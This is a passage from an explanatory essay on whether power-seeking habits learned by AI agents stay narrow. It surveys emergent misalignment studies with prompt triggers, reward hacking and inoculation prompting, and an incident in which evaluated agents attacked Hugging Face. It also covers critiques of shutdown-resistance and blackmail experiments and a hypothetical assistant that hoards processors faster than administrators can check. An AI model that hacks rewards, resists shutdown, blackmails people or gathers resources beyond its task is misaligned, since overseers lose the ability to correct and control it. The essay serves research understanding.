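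The paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for the difference between the first and last checkpoints, but the body gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same two tests. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy does not change the conclusion.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Other experiments found that training on one kind of bad behavior can lead to much worse behavior elsewhere. The best known is by Betley and colleagues, who published it in 2025 and again in *Nature* in 2026. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers fine-tuned a finished language model, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. In every example, a user asked for help with programming and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Afterwards the model sometimes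 praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

Models in two control groups did not become broadly misaligned. One group was trained on secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but in its training data the users had asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The effect therefore seemed to depend on what the flawed code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

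Other groups have reproduced the effect with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

This spread differs from the misfiring of a heuristic. A model that had learned only the rule "when asked for code, include a flaw" might put flaws into spreadsheets, but it would not praise Nazis. Training seems to have changed something more general than a link between one cue and one action, so testing only for the trained behavior in new contexts would miss most of the change.

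Cues in the prompt still strongly affect whether the behavior appears. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent flawed code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the same questions came with instructions to write the answer inside a piece of Python code, the rate was 22.3 percent.

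In another experiment they trained the model on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. GPT-4.1 models trained on the flawed code for legitimate purposes gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o showed very little of this effect.

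A cue can even trigger the behavior it forbids. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models their name, using the same format as the training answers. Most of the models nearly always answered "Hitler" with the instruction and rarely or never without it. Some also answered "Hitler" when given the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning but shares most of the words.

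In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how far the effect would spread. Before fine-tuning a model, they gave it questions and recorded its internal activity for each one as a long list of numbers. They measured how far each list was from the average list for the training examples. Across 12 combinations of models and training data, the fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to questions whose lists were further from that average. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

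This figure makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the random variation, and they reported the correlation from the layer of each network where it was strongest. Adding a few random tokens to a question could also change the answers considerably, and distance did not reliably predict these changes. The general pattern still seems sound, since the correlation was close to zero for the same models before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the effect was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict where the effect would appear.

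The form of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

The behavior spread beyond the context in which it was learned, but unevenly, which is not quite what either side in the dispute over power-seeking predicted. A model trained only on code could go wrong in conversations about medicine, but the behavior was often strongest where a question resembled the training examples. Someone who tested Dubiński's mixed models only on ordinary questions could easily have concluded that they were safe.

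### From cheating on tests to wider misbehavior

Developers are more likely to create a bad habit by accident, by rewarding a model that has found a way to cheat, than by fine-tuning it on deliberately bad examples. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such a shortcut can sometimes grow into a general strategy of pursuing whatever the scorer can be made to reward.

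MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to hack their rewards in Anthropic's training environments also became misaligned in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues report that this misalignment depended on the context after further training on human feedback, and that it was much weaker when the training instructions had presented hacking as acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*.

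*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a later test with similar results. Misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack their rewards, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models that hacked under inoculation prompts ended up about as well aligned as models that had never hacked. Cheating alone was therefore not enough to cause the wider misbehavior, which also depended on the instructions under which the model learned to cheat. The researchers tried to get the same protection by training a model on documents that described hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model came to endorse that view, but the misalignment still spread.

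These results suggest one way a power-seeking heuristic could spread. If developers accidentally rewarded the office assistant for taking other teams' processors, it might learn to take processors and also become more willing to deceive its supervisors or break other rules. Nobody has shown this for a habit of gathering resources, and the inoculation results suggest that it would depend on whether the assistant's instructions had allowed it to take the processors.

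A much larger case of agents going beyond their task occurred in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test of their computer security skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly concerned with how their evaluation was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks.

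This may be a habit from training, since rewards could leave a model with a lasting tendency to seek high scores. An evaluation normally does not change a model's weights, so a good score there would no longer bring the reward that produced the tendency. In the terms used for the office assistant, the agents would have been pursuing a familiar target without the reward.

The agents may instead have reasoned about their situation from scratch. They had been told to complete a task, could not complete it, and could infer that a program would judge the result. They could become interested in how that program worked without any special attachment to scores. In *Instrumental Choices*, models took shortcuts most often on blocked jobs, which put them in a similar position on a much smaller scale.

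Both explanations could be true of the same agent, since it could be concerned with its score out of habit but act on that concern in new ways. The investigators could not settle the question because their work did not cover earlier incidents during the agents' training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for investigations of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior.

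### The chimpanzee that asked for oranges

In the 1970s, researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. His longest "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Herbert Terrace, the psychologist in charge, at first hoped Nim would learn to talk. After systematically reviewing the recordings, he concluded that the trainers had been giving Nim unintended hints, and that he might simply have learned to keep signing until he got a treat. Other researchers had mistaken similar habits for grammar.

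In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute warn that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want, could repeat these mistakes. They argue that many of the studies were too weak to show whether AI systems scheme, though they do not deny that they might.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues complain that striking anecdotes get more attention than rates, and that many studies lack a proper control condition. If a model is told to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. But a model that is told to recommend one dessert and also learns that another is better may waver in much the same way, and nobody would call that dangerous. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis which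 found that unclear instructions explained much of the resistance to shutdown in one well-known experiment.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to scenarios that leave a model few options except a bad one. Their example is an experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional executive after the researchers had ruled out other ways to reach the goal. Such an experiment shows what a model can do under pressure, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

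Summerfield and colleagues also argue that researchers have often not specified what would count as evidence of scheming, and that they use words such as "pretend" and "know" without ruling out simpler explanations. They apply this criticism to the claim that models often know when they are being evaluated. In their view, a model's ability to tell whether a transcript comes from a test does not show that the model recognizes its own situation.

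They also answer objections they expect from other researchers. One is that a single example can establish a worst case. They reply that if a tennis player calls one good serve out, we need to see more calls before we can tell cheating from a mistake. Another objection is that AI develops much faster than chimpanzees do, so waiting for perfect experiments could be dangerous. They accept that the analogy fails here and that early publication is sometimes justified, but think the field has put too much weight on speed. A third objection is that schemes appear openly in models' written reasoning. They find this suggestive, but reply that the text may only partly reflect the process that produces a model's behavior.

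The criticism applies to some of the newer studies more than others. The scenarios for the OLMo model often suggest the behavior that the judges look for, much as Nim's trainers did. *Instrumental Choices* has matched versions of each job, reports rates and does not tell the models to reach their goal no matter what. Summerfield and colleagues themselves praise the original work on emergent misalignment for carefully testing when the behavior generalizes.

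### Telling a habit from a plan

When a language model takes resources, researchers need to know whether it is acting out of habit or following a plan. The most direct test is to make the action useless and see whether the model continues, much as experimenters change the reward a trained animal gets for a task.

*Instrumental Choices* included a test of this kind, in which a shortcut was permitted but useless. The models almost always left it alone, which counts against a simple habit of taking whatever is available. But a model could still have a habit of using the nearest tool that might help when the official procedure fails. The official procedure worked in that version, so nothing would have triggered this habit. A better test would block the official procedure and offer a shortcut that the model could find out was useless before taking it. A model acting on the habit would still take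 the shortcut, but one that worked out the consequences would not. None of the eight versions combined a blocked procedure with a useless shortcut.

Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping an action equally useful while changing features that should not matter to a planner. The Python format raised the rate of misaligned answers from almost nothing to more than a fifth, even though it did not affect whether such answers would serve any goal. This looks much more like the effect of a learned cue than of a plan.

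Transcripts are of limited help in telling planning from habit. An analysis of the 86 shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, done mostly by other AI models, confirmed 83 as attempts to complete the task. In 74 of these, the model had first tried the official procedure, and in 78 it had connected the shortcut to its task in writing. This behavior is consistent with planning, but also with a habit of trying something else after a failure and then giving a plausible explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' interests.

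To learn more about where the behavior comes from, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on tasks where extra resources improve the score and the other on equally difficult tasks where they don't. If only the first copy took resources in a new setting, its training must have caused the difference. Making the resources useless would then show whether that copy had learned a habit of taking them or a better understanding of what they were for.

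## Agents that change the environment their habits were learned in

In the experiments described so far, someone else made the agent's surroundings unfamiliar, for example by moving a coin or blocking an official procedure. An agent can also cause distribution shift through its own actions, which is called *self-induced distribution shift*. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a program that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If the drivers brake, fewer collisions happen than the program predicted, as intended. By contrast, if developers train a crash predictor on summer data, the first snow changes road conditions regardless of what the program does.

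An agent can cause such a shift by making mistakes that lead it into situations it never met in training, by behaving in ways that other people respond to, or by rebuilding its surroundings. All three matter for power-seeking because an agent with more power usually has more influence over what it meets next.

### Drifting into unfamiliar situations

In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy the recorded actions of an expert. Suppose developers train a program to steer in a racing game on recordings of a skilled player. The player stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings contain few examples of steering at the edge. One bad turn takes the program to the edge, where it is more likely to make another.

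Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 how costly this can be. Let ε be the probability that the agent makes a mistake in the situations the expert meets, let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ *T*²ε

*T* is squared in the bound because the agent may make about *T*ε mistakes, and each can spoil up to *T* later steps. With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 100, the highest total loss possible over 100 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the figure would be *T*ε, or 1.

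A simple case lies between these figures. Suppose the agent has a 0.01 probability of making its first mistake at each step and does everything wrong from then on. The expected number of wrong steps is about 0.5 over 10 steps and about 37 over 100 steps, so making the task ten times as long leads to about 70 times as many wrong steps.

Mistakes do less damage if the agent can recover from them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the agent's extra cost by *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately, *T* is the length of the task, and ε is the error rate in the situations the agent gets into. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the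 task.

To get a low error rate in those situations, the agent has to train on them. Ross and his co-authors proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert does the task, and the agent learns to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The agent does the task, and the developers record every situation it gets into.
3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each situation.
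4. The developers add these answers to the earlier data and train the agent again on all of it.
5. They repeat the process from step 2.

In the racing game, an agent trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were all alike and showed no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the agent no longer fell off the track. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so agents that only copied it got stuck when they ended up right beside one. DAgger agents encountered that situation during training and learned to get out of it.

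The method requires a place where the agent can make mistakes safely and an expert who knows what to do in any situation the agent reaches. The Mario expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of each action. Such an expert would be much harder to provide for an office assistant that had gained control of a company's accounts, since few people have ever been in that position.

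Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that ordinary imitation is less fragile than many researchers had inferred from the *T*² bound. That bound takes the error rate as given, whereas they studied how performance improves with more demonstrations. They used a loss that penalizes the agent for giving the expert's action a low probability. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the agent uses one rule throughout the task, and that it can represent the expert's rule. Under these conditions, the agent's shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task, even if it never trains on its own mistakes. They add that training with an expert's corrections probably has real advantages in practice, but that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

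Ross and colleagues also tested a task in which the agent had little influence on its next situation. The agent read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess about each letter to help with the next. Agents trained with the previous letter always correct got 83.6 percent of letters right, and DAgger raised this only to 85.5 percent. A wrong guess changed only a small part of what the agent saw next, because the image of the next letter stayed the same. Drift is therefore a bigger problem for agents whose actions largely determine their next situation.

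Compounding error somewhat supports the view that learned power-seeking stays narrow. Taking control of an institution would require many dependent steps. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a mistake that ruins the attempt, an agent would complete 100 steps 37 percent of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. But this assumes that the agent cannot correct its mistakes, and gathering spare processors one at a time does not require a long series of dependent steps.

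### When other people respond

An agent that makes no mistakes can still change its environment if people react to it. In the simplest case, which computer scientists call *performative prediction*, a prediction affects the outcome it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the fastest road, which then becomes congested.

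Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from a bank that charges higher interest to customers it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group of customers would default 10 percent of the time if the bank predicted no risk, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real rate:

actual default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

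The bank first predicts that 10 percent of its customers will default, and 15 percent do. It retrains on the new data and predicts 15 percent, and 17.5 percent default. The table continues this loop and shows a second one, in which each percentage point predicted raises the real rate by 1.2 points.

| Round | Predicted (effect 0.5) | Actual (effect 0.5) | Predicted (effect 1.2) | Actual (effect 1.2) |
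|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 22% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% | 22% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.8% | 36.4% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 19.4% | 53.7% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 19.7% | 74.4% | 99.3% |

With the weaker effect, the predictions approach 20 percent. A prediction of exactly 20 percent would come true, so retraining would not change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning no other model would do better on the data this one produces. With the stronger effect, retraining drives the predictions up until nearly everyone defaults.

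They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

*s* < γ/β

Here *s* is the sensitivity of the environment, the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ measures how steeply the loss curves upward around the best model, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data changes. If the bank minimizes squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges when *s* is below 1. An effect of 0.5 meets this condition, but an effect of 1.2 does not.

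Later work relaxes these conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge for a wider range of losses under slightly different assumptions about how the data respond. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data that only partly react to the model, which lowers the effective sensitivity. If half of the bank's customers had fixed interest rates and defaulted 10 percent of the time, an effect of 1.2 on the others would average 0.6 across all customers, and the predictions would settle at 25 percent.

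There may also be no stable model. Suppose the navigation app recommends one of two roads, and whichever it recommends becomes the slower one. Every round of retraining will then make it switch to the other road.

A stable model can have a higher error than an unstable one. At the bank's stable prediction of 20 percent, the average squared error is 0.16, counting each default as 1 and each repayment as 0. If the bank predicted no risk at all, only 10 percent of the customers would default, and the error would be 0.10. The false prediction has a lower error because it leads to low interest rates, which make the customers' behavior easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some cases the only stable model has the highest error of any model once the environment has responded.

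The office assistant could set off a loop of this kind. In training, a processor that looked idle was one that nobody needed. After the assistant has taken idle processors for a few weeks, other teams may start running pointless programs on theirs to make them look busy. The assistant would then find fewer processors to take, and the ones it took might belong to the teams that trusted it most. Retraining could adapt the assistant to the teams' new behavior, but they might change their behavior again in response.

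The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that simple rules fail in such settings, where others compete and respond: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, reply that other people are so hard to predict that a simple rule may do at least as well as a complicated one, for the same reason that take-the-best can beat regression on a small sample. One such rule treats all of an opponent's moves as equally likely and picks the action with the highest average payoff. They discuss a large computer tournament in which such rules competed with more complex strategies, but it used one-shot games with simultaneous moves, so no player could study another's habit and exploit it, as the other teams in the office could.

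### Rewards for changing the users

The bank's false prediction became more accurate because it changed the customers. Krueger and colleagues asked whether training could lead a system to improve its predictions this way without anyone intending it. For example, a program that recommends news stories might predict clicks well because it has learned what its readers like, or because it has driven away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

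The researchers call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learning method does not respond to it. Training a program only on its immediate score does not reward it for changing readers now to predict them better next month. To find out what happens when developers add a second level of learning, the researchers used population-based training, which trains many programs at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of programs from the best fifth.

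In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best prediction was zero for each. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict the next time. In another test, an agent played a repeated game against its own past behavior. Defecting earned it half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. The experimenters set the learning algorithm to use only the current round's score, so the agent should always have defected.

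Programs with ordinary training almost always behaved as intended. With population-based training, they often accepted a worse score now for a better one later, especially in large populations. The second level of learning kept whichever programs were doing well, and some were doing well because they had changed their environment earlier. This could happen without any program representing that effect, as long as a tendency to change the environment correlated with high scores.

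In a small test of Q-learning, a model-free method, three of five agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time without a second level of learning. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its cooperative moves tend to coincide with good scores that the previous move earned.

The researchers then simulated a news service. Seeing a story increased a reader's interest in similar stories, and readers used the service less when its stories didn't interest them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The researchers had built these influences into the simulation, so it shows that the training method can amplify them but doesn't measure how strong they are among real readers.

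Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training for recommenders with an accuracy above about 60 percent, and less shift for those below that level. This is probably because only fairly accurate recommenders could benefit from changing their readers.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves each program to a different copy of the environment, so that a different program benefits from any change the first one makes. In the two simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to close to its level under ordinary training, although the rate was still as high as 20 percent in some small populations. It did not work well in the news simulation.

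When a company runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the most successful one, it adds a similar second level of learning by hand. If developers chose between versions of the office assistant this way, they might keep one that did well because it had made other teams dependent on it. Making teams dependent would be a power-seeking heuristic, even though nobody had rewarded the assistant for gaining influence and it had never planned to.

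### Rebuilding the surroundings

Biologists call it *niche construction* when organisms change their surroundings and, with them, the conditions their descendants face. Beavers build dams and bees build hives. Clothes and heated houses keep the air next to our skin warm, which lets people live in places far colder than those where most of our ancestors evolved.

The modern food supply shows that niche construction can also create a mismatch. People liked sweet food, so they planted sugar cane, built refineries and paid for whatever tasted best. Their liking for sweetness had worked partly because sugar was scarce, and by acting on it they made sugar plentiful. Nobody had to plan this. A company that repeatedly drops the less popular of two biscuits and tries variations on the other will gradually move toward whatever people most want to eat, and toward healthy food only if health affects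 sales. The process resembles population-based training, with sales as the score. No single person rebuilt the food supply, and most people who live with the results had no part in it.

Heating works better than the food supply because people feel the cold directly and adjust the heating until they feel warm, which is close to what their bodies need. In the food supply, people respond to taste and companies respond to sales, while the effects on health take decades to appear. Agents that change their environment tend to preserve whatever they can observe and act on. If they preserve a cue, such as taste, rather than the payoff, such as health, they can make the mismatch worse by building more efficiently.

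Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, simulated agents that rebuilt their world with empowerment as their only goal. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can bring about. The agents lived in a small world inspired by the game Minecraft, where they could pick up, place and destroy blocks of earth. Before each action, an agent simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 steps from every position it could move to next, and chose the position from which it could reach the most places.

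The researchers gave the same decision method to agents with different bodies. Agents that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and built staircases. Flying agents cleared away blocks, which were only obstacles to them. Agents that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where they were. The climbing and flying agents each ended up with a world that gave them more empowerment than it would have given the other kind.

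The agents also changed their environment to avoid danger. When a stream of lava divided their world, they usually built a bridge to the larger side. When lava spread over the ground, they built islands, dug caves or stopped it with dams and trenches, and none died in about 50 trials. Actions that led to death scored badly because a dead agent cannot reach any other place, so the agents avoided lava without being instructed to.

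These agents had a perfect model of their world and calculated their options before every move instead of acting on learned habits, so the simulations do not show that a learned heuristic would do as well. They do show that an agent can reshape its surroundings to suit itself without aiming at any particular design. These changes can also make the surroundings worse for other agents. For example, the climber's staircase would have obstructed a flying agent.

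### Whether power makes mismatch worse

Power lets an agent change its surroundings faster, which can take it out of its native environment sooner. Suppose an office has 600 spare processors, and the assistant does 20 tasks a day and keeps one unneeded processor after each, so the spares run out in 30 days. If the administrators check every five days, they find 100 processors missing at the first check and can correct the assistant while 500 are left. If the assistant has permission to take ten at a time, all 600 are gone in three days, before the first check.

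The extra power made the mismatch worse because the habit used up what it relied on, and did so faster than anyone could correct it. The same can happen if the assistant provokes other people to respond, or if it harms someone whose losses do not affect its reward.

Suppose the assistant also has permission to buy processors, and does so whenever fewer than 600 are spare. The office then continues to resemble its training environment, and the habit keeps working. This requires that the assistant can detect when spare capacity is running out and restore it before the shortage does damage, and that nobody stops it. An agent that understood which regularities its habits depended on could do this deliberately, but a second habit of buying processors when few are left would be enough.

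The repair keeps the habit working but does not necessarily benefit anyone. The company pays for processors it does not need, and the assistant has gained more influence over its spending. A system that changes its surroundings to protect its reward may also move further from what its developers wanted. If their scoring rule was wrong, a mismatch that made the habit fail would have done less harm than the repair.

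An agent's ability to change its environment weakens the argument that power-seeking heuristics stay narrow. That argument rests on the assumption that situations offering large-scale power lack the structure the heuristics rely on. Cars work well only on fairly smooth, firm ground, yet people can drive across whole continents because they have built roads. Similarly, a power-seeking habit that works only in narrow conditions could still gain a lot of power if the agent, or people who profit from it, kept extending those conditions. For example, a company might standardize its records so that an assistant can handle them, which would widen the range of settings where the assistant's habits work.

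Self-induced shift can also limit power-seeking. An agent may run out of resources to take, provoke people into revoking its access, or end up in situations where its skills fail. Which of these effects is stronger depends on how quickly the agent changes its surroundings compared with how quickly it or a supervisor can respond.

A test before release takes place before the agent has had time to change its surroundings. On its first day, the assistant would have 600 spare processors and colleagues with no reason to hide their own, so it would behave much as it did in training. To see how it behaves later, testers would have to let it work long enough to use up its resources, in an office where other teams can respond.
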